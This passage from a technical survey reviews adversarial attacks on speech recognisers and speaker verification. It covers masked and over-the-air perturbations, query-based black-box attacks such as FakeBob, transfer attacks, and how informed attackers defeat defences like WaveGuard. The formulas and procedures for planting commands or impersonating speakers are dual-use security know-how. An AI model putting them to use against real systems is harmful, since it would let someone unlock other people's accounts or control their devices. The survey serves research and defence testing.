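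Cisse and colleagues had mostly failed at the same task with altered spectrograms. The two attacks also differed in loss and target network, so the move to the waveform may not fully explain why the later one succeeded. Repeated steps were also essential, because a single FGSM step had failed.

CTC is not the most efficient loss for this purpose. If the network already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", minimising CTC also makes the A more A-like, which uses up perturbation for nothing. Carlini and Wagner's improved loss keeps the frame sequence from a first successful attack and penalises a frame only while some wrong character outscores the right one:

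ℓ = max(max over t′ ≠ t of y_t′ − y_t, 0)

Here y_t is the network's score for the wanted character. (The published formula has the two scores reversed, which would penalise frames that are already right.) They also gave each character its own constant, so that one difficult character no longer forced a larger constant on the rest. The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, about 1.3% of the peak. However, these examples worked reliably only with a greedy decoder, which takes the likeliest character in each frame. With a beam-search decoder, which compares several sequences, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly.

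Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier than making it output chosen text, and a perturbation below −45 dB could do it. Making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took a perturbation averaging −20 dB and more computation. Making it output a different character in every frame, the maximum of 50 characters per second, took a perturbation of −18 dB.

All of these results were for files fed directly into the recogniser. Slight random noise, too weak to spoil an ordinary recording, could remove the planted sentence. Making the examples withstand such noise required distortion about 10 dB louder. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

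### Hiding the change beneath louder sounds

A limit on the perturbation's largest sample treats a change during a pause the same as a change under a loud vowel, although people hear the first much more easily. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders use models of masking to decide which details to drop. These models give a hearing threshold for every frame and frequency of a recording, and an attacker can try to keep the perturbation below it.

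As the gradient passed back through the Fourier step to the waveform, Schönherr and colleagues multiplied each component by a factor between 0 and 1, which stopped further changes wherever the perturbation had reached its limit. A tolerance λ let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. They used forced alignment to place each sound of the target sentence where it suited the existing audio.

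In the table, the word error rate is measured against the attacker's sentence, so lower means a more successful attack:

| Version, speech recordings, 500 steps | Word error rate | Average excess over threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Thresholds, λ = 20 dB | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Thresholds and forced alignment, λ = 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The thresholds made the attack much quieter but much less reliable, and forced alignment restored some of the reliability. With λ = 40 dB and up to 5,000 steps, 98 of 100 attacks on speech produced the target exactly. Running 500 steps on a ten-second file took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

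Twenty-two listeners transcribed original and attacked speech about equally well, getting 12.59% and 12.61% of words wrong, respectively, and none made out the hidden sentence. In a separate test, 27 listeners with usable responses rated the masked versions above the unmasked ones but usually rated the original highest, which suggests they could still hear a difference.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss instead:

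loss = recognition loss + α · average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ(k) is the masking threshold. Anything under the threshold adds no penalty. Optimising both terms from the start worked poorly, so the attack first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, then moves its energy below the threshold. The attacked model was Lingvo, a speech recogniser that takes filter-bank features as input. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unmodified recordings without error.

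Eighty people took part in the listening tests, and Qin and colleagues excluded three who failed control questions:

| Listeners' answer | Untouched audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It contains noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| "It is identical to the original" | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the original as more natural | 50% expected | 82% | 66% |

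A listener who hears only the attacked version would rarely suspect that it had been altered, but people who compared it with the original could tell the two apart more often than chance.

### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

Neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor this masked one ever succeeded in simulated rooms. A room adds echoes, which engineers describe with an impulse response, which is what a microphone in the room records when the loudspeaker plays a single click. Convolving a sound with the impulse response adds a delayed, weakened copy of the sound for every echo. Convolution is linear, so the gradient passes through it easily. Attackers rarely know the exact room, so they usually minimise the average loss over many rooms.

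Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did this for DeepSpeech:

minimise the average over h and v of CTC(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + v, t) + c‖δ‖

where h is one of 615 recorded impulse responses, ∗ is convolution, v is random noise, and B is a filter that keeps the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce. They then played the results in a real meeting room, through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and over FM radio. For two four-second music clips and three short phrases, they found examples that succeeded in all ten plays by both routes.

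These perturbations were loud, with SNRs ranging from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is nearly as strong as the music. Of the 25 listeners for each clip, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, although none heard the phrase. The perfect success rates also involve selection, because Yakura and Sakuma played some 500 intermediate versions of each attack and reported the quietest one that succeeded every time. An attacker who couldn't rehearse in the room should expect worse results. Without the impulse responses, the "hello world" attack succeeded only when the perturbation was stronger than the music, at an SNR of about −4 dB.

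Qin and colleagues attempted whole sentences, but only in simulation. They optimised the attacks over random rooms and tested them in 100 new ones. About 63% to 65% of the attacks succeeded, or 50% when they also applied masking. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of untouched sentences entirely correctly in those rooms, so ordinary speech was hard to recognise there too. Making the attacks robust also made them much easier to hear, as 83% of listeners heard noise in the masked version, compared with 6% for clean audio.

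### Overfitting to the frame boundaries

Besides echoes, a small shift in timing can also disrupt an attack. Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, added up to 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of audio made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and fed it directly to DeepSpeech. The transcription then differed from the planted sentence by up to 30 characters, but the sentence reappeared when the silence was 320 or 640 samples long. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so those delays put the frame boundaries back where they had been during the optimisation, which had fitted the attack to that particular division of the sound. Qin and colleagues' examples showed the same pattern with a period of 512 samples, the frame step they used for Lingvo.

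A real attacker can't control this alignment. At 16 kHz, sound travels about 2.1 cm between samples, so moving the microphone by that much shifts the frames by one sample. Dörr and colleagues addressed this by adding a random amount of silence before the recording at every optimisation step. Over 1,000 steps, this covers 306 of the 320 possible offsets on average. Three of their four speech examples then worked at every offset, and the fourth was never more than one character off.

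This helped less over the air. They placed a loudspeaker 10 cm from a microphone and averaged 20 recordings of each example:

| Target length | Characters wrong, original method | Characters wrong, random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| 51 | 35.3 | 29.6 |
| 22 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 30.3 | 24.7 |

Dörr and colleagues call the improvement significant in all four cases, but in one it is only 0.3 characters out of 22, and no average comes close to the target. Part of the problem was the recogniser, DeepSpeech, which also got between 15 and 24 characters wrong on the unattacked recordings. Dörr and colleagues cite a success rate of at most 3.7% in real playback for a 2019 follow-up by Schönherr and colleagues, which simulated rooms.

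### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 objective almost unchanged. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied it to DeepSpeech with recordings of 109 speakers and 16 target phrases, then tested whether speaker-recognition models still recognised the voices. At a threshold that accepts one impostor in a thousand, one model matched every speaker when the target was "yes", but only 44% when it was a very long sentence. Dar and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the speech sounds in the target, but longer targets also need louder perturbations, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

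Attacks on other kinds of models also use masking. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) combines it with PGD to attack networks that remove noise from speech. The attacker perturbs the complex spectrogram, which keeps the phase, so they can convert it to sound without estimating the phase.

For playback, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) replaces the measured impulse responses with a neural network that predicts how a recording will sound after it passes through a loudspeaker and microphone. The attacker includes this network in the optimisation. *ClearMask* (2025) describes attackers estimating the response of the actual room instead, and mentions an attack that uses reverberation as the perturbation.

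Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, combined masking, more than 700 simulated rooms, a filter for the loudspeaker and microphone, and random time shifts. The target, Wav2Vec2, reads the waveform directly, but it also divides the sound into windows, so alignment still matters. Protopopov played each attack ten times through a portable speaker to a laptop:

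| Simulated effects | Masking weight | Exact successes | Word error rate | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 of 10 | 44% | 1.0 hours |
| All | 0.15 | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| All but the device filter | 0.15 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| All but time shifts | 0.15 | 1 of 10 | 24% | 5.0 hours |
| All but rooms | 0.15 | 0 of 10 | 87% | 1.1 hours |

Leaving out the simulated rooms harmed the attack most. Masking is meant to make the perturbation quieter, but it unexpectedly made the attack more reliable. This may be because the masked version went through far more optimisation, as the program raised the masking weight only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room. The masked perturbation was still audible as noise, and higher weights took too long to reach. With ten plays per setting, the difference between one success and four could easily be luck,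 but the word error rates differ in the same direction.

Other work has returned to altering features, but now computes the gradient through the whole pipeline. Liao and colleagues argue that defences can now resist small additions to the waveform. In their tests, PGD on the waveform made Whisper-small get 61% of words wrong, but the same examples made four versions trained to resist attacks get only 8% to 10% wrong. The strongest waveform attack they tried reached 30% to 39% on those versions. Their own attack, which alters learned features and rebuilds the speech with a vocoder, reached 67% to 71%. However, the attacks do not change the waveform by equal amounts. Liao and colleagues limit the change to the learned features, so the rebuilt waveform can differ from the original by much more than a defence against small additions is designed to handle.

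All of these attacks need a model's weights, whether the target's own or a substitute's. The other ingredients are easier to get: the Jacobian of the acoustic features follows from their formulas, the masking thresholds from the recording, and the echoes from a simulator or a public collection. But ∇_f L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, depends on every layer of the network. Kamel and colleagues point out that production systems rarely expose their internals, and treat white-box results as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. A white-box result is such a bound only if it comes from the strongest white-box attack available. After Cisse and colleagues' failed attempts in 2017, making a model transcribe a chosen sentence seemed nearly impossible even with the weights, but a few months later Carlini and Wagner did it every time.

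## What the weights supply and the cost of working without them

An attacker needs up to five things to compute and use an exact gradient. An attacker who can only send recordings to a hosted speech service usually lacks at least three of them.

| Requirement | What the attacker needs it for | What an outsider usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The order of the steps in the chain rule | Nothing certain |
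| Weights | The numbers in those steps | Nothing |
| Exact preprocessing | The size and scale of the features, and the path back to the waveform | A reasonable guess, since most systems use variants of the same formulas |
| Loss | The number to raise or lower | A loss of their own, if the service returns scores |
| A way to feed in features | Attacks that stop at the feature table | Nothing, since the service takes sound |

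The loss is the easiest of these to replace. An attacker can use any number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired mistake, whatever loss the engineers trained with. But the attacker has to calculate that number from the model's output. Some services return a score for every label or every enrolled speaker, while others return only the decision, so most small changes to the sound don't change the output. Speaker verification also has a hidden threshold, which the score must reach before the system accepts a voice.

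### The price of one gradient

With the weights, one forward and one backward pass produce the slopes for every input number at once, whether there are four of them or 16,000. Without the weights, an attacker who sees scores can still measure the slopes one at a time, by nudging each number up and down and comparing the results:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small amount, and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This method, called two-sided finite differences, takes two queries per number:

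| Input | Numbers | Queries for one gradient | Queries for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-value example | 4 | 8 | 800 |
| 98 × 13 MFCCs | 1,274 | 2,548 | 254,800 |
| 98 × 40 log-mel values | 3,920 | 7,840 | 784,000 |
| One second of sound | 16,000 | 32,000 | 3.2 million |

At ten queries a second, 100 steps on one second of sound would take 3.7 days. Nudging each number only upwards and comparing the result with a single unaltered query nearly halves the number of queries, but gives less accurate slopes. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) calculate that even this method takes 80,000 queries for a five-second clip, which they consider prohibitive.

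An outsider who can submit only audio, not mel values, can still achieve the lower query count by knowing the preprocessing. The gradient for the waveform is Jᵀ∇_f L, a weighted sum of the 3,920 rows of the Jacobian. Anyone who knows the preprocessing can compute those rows for a given recording, so only the 3,920 weights are unknown. Perturbing the waveform along 3,920 independent combinations of the rows would reveal the weights in 7,840 queries. If the classifier uses 13 MFCCs per frame, 2,548 queries would be enough. This argument is only theoretical. The black-box attacks described below don't use this method, and a service that rounds its scores would spoil many of the measurements.

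### Estimating the gradient from random directions

A much cheaper method nudges all the samples at once, in random directions. The attacker draws a list of random numbers u, one per sample, and queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along u. Multiplying u by that slope gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, and averaging over many draws improves it:

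g ≈ (1/mσ) · Σⱼ L(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ

The sum runs over m queries, with each u paired with its opposite. This method is a natural evolution strategy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, used it with m = 50 in FakeBob, an attack that makes a speaker-recognition system mistake one person for another. FakeBob runs BIM with this estimate in place of the true gradient.

For one second of sound with slopes of equal size, an estimate from 50 queries would get only about 51.6% of the signs right. A step using those signs would still have 3% of the full effect, about four times the effect of typical random noise of the same size. Errors in successive estimates are independent, so they partly cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the majority sign across the estimates would be correct for about 62% of the samples, and a perturbation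 with those signs would have roughly a quarter of the full effect.

FakeBob also has to find the hidden threshold. It starts from the score of a rejected recording, sets a goal slightly above it, and perturbs the recording until its score reaches the goal. If the system still rejects the recording, FakeBob raises the goal and perturbs it again. When the system accepts the recording, its score is a slight overestimate of the threshold. In one test the true threshold was 1.45 and the estimate was 1.47.

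Chen and colleagues attacked two older statistical systems, i-vector and GMM, on three tasks. Each attack aimed for a particular speaker and could see the scores. Multiplying the average number of steps by 50 gives the number of queries:

| Task | Queries, i-vector | Queries, GMM | Success, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a speaker from a fixed group | 6,200 | 2,000 | 99% |
| Accept or reject one claimed speaker | 4,200 | 1,950 | 99% |
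| Choose a speaker or reject the voice | 4,300 | 1,900 | 99% |

The recordings in the first task lasted three to four seconds. At 16 kHz, estimating a single gradient for such a recording by finite differences would take about 100,000 queries or more, while the whole attack on the i-vector system averaged 6,200. The SNR was around 30 dB. Results were similar on a third system, which uses a neural network. When the i-vector system could choose a speaker or reject the voice, the attack averaged 1,600 queries to imitate somebody of the same gender and 7,000 to imitate somebody of another gender. Finding the threshold took another 10 to 13 minutes, which at the attack's usual pace would add 1,200 to 1,500 queries if the averages don't already include them.

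FakeBob also succeeded in all 100 attempts on Talentedsoft, a commercial service that returned scores, within 2,500 queries on average. Microsoft Azure returned only a decision and one of three confidence levels, so the attackers had to make examples on their own model. Azure's identification service accepted 26% of these examples as the chosen speaker. Its verification service rejected 190 of 200 examples as too noisy and accepted one. The paper reports a 10% success rate for verification because it counts only the ten examples that Azure evaluated.

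The quiet perturbations worked when the attackers submitted files directly. Attacks played through a loudspeaker needed much louder perturbations, with average SNRs of 6 to 10 dB. On the i-vector task where the system could choose a speaker or reject the voice, these louder perturbations always worked at up to one metre with one combination of loudspeaker and phone, but only 10% worked at eight metres. At one metre, the success rate was 76% to 80% on the other two i-vector tasks, and 75% to 80% when a different phone recorded the sound. In a listening test, people heard noise 85% of the time in adversarial recordings that still worked after playback, compared with 11% of the time in ordinary recordings.

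### Searching without a gradient

A genetic algorithm searches without estimating slopes. It keeps a population of altered recordings, scores each one with the model, and combines the best into a new generation, adding a little random noise. Alzantot and colleagues used this method to attack a keyword spotter that returned the probability of every label. Their algorithm builds each new recording from the audio samples of two parents, favouring parents with a high probability for the target word. It stops when the model outputs the target word or after 500 generations.

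Alzantot and colleagues took 50 recordings of each of ten words and tried to turn every recording into each of the other nine words, for 4,500 attacks in total. The attack succeeded 87% of the time, and an untargeted version always succeeded. The noise affected only the lowest eight of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample could move by more than about 0.8% of full scale. In a test, 23 listeners still heard the original word in 89% of the altered clips and the target word in 0.6%. The attack took a median of 37 seconds on one graphics card. Alzantot and colleagues don't report the attack's population size or number of queries, so it is unknown how many queries it would need against a remote service.

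Taori and colleagues tried the harder task of making DeepSpeech output a chosen transcript. Their attack starts with a genetic algorithm that raises the rate of random changes whenever progress stalls, and it filters the noise to keep it mostly above 7,000 Hz, where people hear less well. Once the output is within two character edits of the target, the attack switches to finite differences, but estimates the gradient for only 100 randomly chosen audio samples at each step. Under a limit on the largest change to any sample, estimating the gradient along random directions would probably have worked better, because every sample could then change at every step.

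Each of the 100 recordings had two common English words as its target. After up to 3,000 generations, 35% of the attacks produced the exact target phrase. With access to the weights, Carlini and Wagner had succeeded every time on the same 100 recordings, using whole sentences as targets.

The other two headline figures make the black-box attack look better than it was. Taori and colleagues report that the output was 89.25% similar to the target, but they divide the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript. The average error of 2.3 characters is about a fifth of a typical two-word target. They also report a 94.6% correlation between the original and altered sound. If the added noise is unrelated to the speech, that corresponds to an SNR of only about 9 dB, with the noise at a third of the speech's amplitude. The 99.9% they give for Carlini and Wagner's attack corresponds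 to about 27 dB.

The attack also needs more access than a typical outsider would have. Taori and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as someone who sees only the text a service returns, but their algorithm uses DeepSpeech's score for every character in every frame. With text alone, nearly all candidates in a generation would score the same, so the search would have little basis for choosing among them.

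### Removing what the feature extractor relies on

Attackers without the weights have a much easier option if they will accept any mistake from the recogniser. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) observe that models differ a lot between companies but the signal processing in front of them does not. They hypothesise that recognisers depend on faint components of the speech signal that human listeners don't need.

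The attack, usually called Kenansville, has four steps:

1. Split the recording into components, for example with a Fourier transform.
2. Delete the components weaker than some threshold.
3. Rebuild the sound from the rest and submit it.
4. Compare the new transcript with the original one, adjust the threshold, and repeat.

The attacker needs no gradient, scores or knowledge of the model, because they can tell from the transcript whether the attack has worked. The attack takes fewer than 15 queries, which is plausible for a search over a single threshold, since halving a range 15 times narrows it to one part in 32,768. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that genetic attacks take hundreds of thousands of queries and days of computation per example. For this attack, they report error rates of up to 100% from altering only a few frames, and the altered sound still caused errors after passing through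 a mobile phone network. Vowels were especially vulnerable. Listeners recruited online showed no statistically significant difference in how they perceived the original and altered recordings.

The Kenansville attack can't make a recogniser output chosen words or accept a voice as a particular person's. Its threshold controls how much of the sound the attack removes, but not which mistake the recogniser makes. That is enough for the paper's intended user, a dissident who wants to keep a government from transcribing phone calls or identifying the callers, but not for someone who wants to unlock another person's account.

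| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, keyword spotter | Probability of every label | A chosen word | 87% | Not reported, up to 500 generations |
| Taori and colleagues, DeepSpeech | Character scores for every frame | A chosen two-word phrase | 35% | Not reported, up to 3,000 generations |
| FakeBob, Talentedsoft | Speaker scores | A chosen speaker | 100% | Up to 2,500 on average |
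| Kenansville, speech and speaker recognition | Final output | Any error | Up to 100% | Fewer than 15 |

### What real attackers do

Researchers disagree about how much white-box results reveal about the danger from outsiders. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers concentrate on a kind of attack that criminals have little reason to use. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

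Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which uses several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector sent human analysts 9,174 pages that it could not classify confidently. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple, such as altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping it (20), none of which requires a gradient.

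This sample could miss successful gradient-based attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Such an attack could make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would then never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the pages were made. At the end of the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

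Their description of Facebook's spam defences is more relevant to attacks like FakeBob. The first of four layers detects automated activity and blocks rapid repeated queries. Later layers check the account and its behaviour, and only the last examines the content. A blocked user usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and so learns little about the model. FakeBob's designers reply that an attacker can space the queries out. At one a minute, 2,500 queries would take about 42 hours, which is slow but feasible if the service keeps returning scores.

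Query counts also leave out human effort. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams got perfect scores, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair took 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated them and may have done the least work. Limiting queries therefore restricts one resource an attacker needs, but not necessarily the most important one.

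Apruzzese and colleagues also quote an executive at the security company Sophos, who said that optimising an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks. This argument weakens as software takes less effort to write.

Their evidence comes from spam and phishing, and they misread at least one audio attack. They quote a sentence that appears almost word for word in the FakeBob paper as an example of a strategy with little in common with gradient methods. According to that sentence, existing white-box methods can't be used directly, even with estimated gradients. But the only obstacle in the original is the unknown threshold, and FakeBob then runs BIM with estimated gradients.

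Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and reached a more moderate conclusion. All six attack types they considered were relevant in practice, but research was "often too generous with the attacker". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues for scepticism about gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors, because outsiders have no gradients and can't easily query such systems.

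### Why defenders test with full access

Attackers sometimes have the model's weights, which is one reason to assume that they do. In a 2021 study of phone apps, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who owns a phone has a copy of any keyword spotter that runs on it. Companies also publish speech encoders, which gives attackers the weights for a large part of any system that uses them.

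The other reason is that a defence can block the calculation of gradients without making the model more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. They got around seven, using techniques for cases where the ordinary gradient is missing or misleading. A test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence would not have exposed the problem.

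*WaveGuard* includes such a test of its own method, which detects attacks on DeepSpeech by transcribing each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation g. If the transcripts differ too much, the system flags the recording. An informed attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the target sentence t both times:

minimise CTC(x + δ, t) + CTC(g(x + δ), t)

subject to a limit on the largest sample of δ. Whenever the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit by a fifth and continues. The paper tries five transformations, including conversion to a mel spectrogram and back. Another is linear predictive coding (LPC), which summarises each 25 ms of speech as the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract. Loudness in the table is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, and a detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

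| Transformation | Accuracy, uninformed attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker | Loudness, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | −44.1 dB |
| Fewer bits per sample | 98.5% | 50% | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 100% | 86% | −29.4 dB |
| LPC, louder attack | | 50% | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 95.5% | −29.4 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back, louder attack | | 50% | −15.1 dB |

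All five transformations looked almost perfect against an uninformed attacker, but an informed attacker defeated three of them with fairly quiet perturbations. Filtering offered almost no protection compared with undefended DeepSpeech, which took a perturbation of −45.3 dB to fool. Defeating Mel conversion took about 30 times the amplitude needed against the undefended system, which made the noise clearly audible.

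At −29.4 dB, however, only 34% of the attacks on mel conversion produced the target sentence in the first transcript, so the 95.5% includes many failed attacks. With the coarser samples, attacked recordings were more stable under the transformation than ordinary ones. A defender could flag unusually stable recordings, but an informed attacker could adapt to that too.

An attacker who knows about a defence also needs to model it well. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested whether compressing audio with a neural codec before it reached the recognisers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 would remove perturbations. The codec's encoder turns sound into learned vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. It then does the same to the remaining error with a second codebook,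 and so on. A tiny change to a vector usually leaves its nearest entry unchanged, so the gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere.

They first compared three attackers, all with Whisper's weights. One ignored the codec. Another included it, but computed the gradient as though the codec returned its input unchanged, the same approximation that Carlini and Wagner had used for MP3. The third is described further below. Some of the results for Whisper were:

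| Change to the sound | Limit ε | Codec | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 5.25% |
| Random noise | 0.005 | None | 5.51% |
| PGD | 0.005 | None | 76.78% |
| PGD | 0.001 | None | 38.46% |
| PGD, ignoring the codec | 0.001 | EnCodec | 10.53% |
| PGD, codec approximated | 0.005 | EnCodec | 7.10% |

The comparison with random noise, which many earlier audio studies lack, shows that Whisper's errors came from the direction of the perturbation and not from its size. In the last row, the attacker who knew about the codec did less damage than the one who ignored it, despite a limit five times as large. The two rows use overlapping but different sets of recordings, which is unlikely to explain the gap. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because they are free to ignore it. The result therefore suggests that the attack failed to find good perturbations that exist, rather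 than that the codec is an excellent defence.

Prescott and colleagues confirmed this with the third attacker, who replaces the choice of a single codebook entry with a blend. Entry eⱼ gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ)

where r is the vector to be replaced. The blend changes smoothly with r, so it has a useful gradient. As the attack proceeds, it lowers τ until nearly all the weight falls on the nearest entry. The final test uses the real codec. This attack raised the loss much further and caused substantially more errors when the codec used few or moderately many codebooks. Against the attacker who ignored the codec, a moderate number of codebooks had seemed the safest choice, and that advantage largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack for each codec, so a better one might do still more damage.

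Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Hiding scores and limiting queries are defences of this kind, and either would make FakeBob's direct attack much harder. Neither stops an attacker who computes gradients on another model and needs the service only to test the finished recording.

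## Using the gradients of a separately trained model

A transfer attack takes its gradients from a substitute, a model that the attacker holds in full, and uses the finished sound against a target whose weights the attacker doesn't have. It has three steps:

1. Obtain a substitute that performs the same task. This can be a public model, a model that the attacker trains on public recordings, or an imitation of the target that learns from the target's answers to submitted recordings.
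2. Compute a perturbation on the substitute with any white-box method, and save the result as sound.
3. Submit the sound to the target.

Training a model to imitate a target is harder in speech than in vision because speech recognisers learn from much more data. In their 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which adversarial examples made with such a model rarely transferred to the target until the attackers combined the model with a large open-source recogniser.

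The substitute and target models don't need the same architecture, training data or acoustic features, since the target computes its own features from the sound. For a targeted attack, both must be able to produce the output the attacker wants. Above all, a change that raises the loss on the substitute must also raise it on the target, so their gradients must point in roughly similar directions.

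Suppose the classifier from the earlier four-value example, with weights of 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, is now the substitute. The target has weights of 0.9, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.4, so three of the four signs agree. The original features score 0.36 on the substitute and 0.42 on the target.

| Model attacked | Source of the gradient | Fall in score | ε needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Substitute | 2.0ε | 0.18 |
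| Target | Target | 1.9ε | 0.22 |
| Target | Substitute | 1.5ε | 0.28 |

An attacker who stops at the smallest perturbation that fools the substitute will fail on the target, but would succeed by making the same perturbation about 1.5 times as large. With thousands of inputs, the attack can work even when the two models' gradients agree much less. If their signs match for 60% of equally weighted inputs, the perturbation has a fifth of its full effect on the target, so the attacker needs five times the amplitude, which is 14 dB louder.

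### Separate trainings of one recogniser

In the appendix to their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same split of LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed. Each copy had a word error rate of 8%. They took 98 test recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to plant 11 phrases, such as "open the door", saving both faint and loud versions.

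None of the 17,243 adversarial examples made another copy output the target phrase, and the phrase did not appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. Abdullah and colleagues then trained nine more copies, this time also holding the seed constant, and again no examples transferred. None of the 239,968 examples they made with PGD transferred either, although the substitute transcribed each one as the target phrase with a confidence above 0.9.

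These totals overstate the number of independent tests, because many of the examples are successive versions from the same run. The first experiment had at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase. Even so, if 1,078 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding differences grow during training. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to predict this randomness. This randomness can't be the full explanation, because image networks also vary between training runs and adversarial images often transfer between them.

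The survey's last experiment used much easier targets. The attacker aimed for the transcript that the model already ranked second or third most likely, which might differ from the correct one by only a word or two.

| Target transcript | Transfer, faint perturbation | Transfer, loud perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Second likeliest | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third likeliest | 3% | 31% |
| Chosen phrase | 0% | 0% |

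Loud perturbations transferred much better than faint ones, as expected from the four-value example. A faint perturbation only just crosses the substitute's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the target model's boundary is enough to make it fail.

### Which parts of a recogniser prevent transfer

To find out what makes speech recognisers so different from image classifiers, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, first tried removing parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at zero whatever they removed. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, to transcribe the spoken digits from one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings and attacked each one, keeping only examples that the attacked copy misread with a confidence above 0.99. They set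 no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

They then changed one part at a time, retrained the copies, and measured how often the other copies output the attacker's chosen word:

| Recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original: MFCCs, a recurrent layer, one digit per clip | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
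| One label per clip instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |

The form of the output had the largest effect on transfer. Nearly every example transferred when the model gave one label per clip, but almost none did when it output four digits. If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four should transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), which roughly matches the four-digit result. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million, without accounting for the much larger vocabulary.

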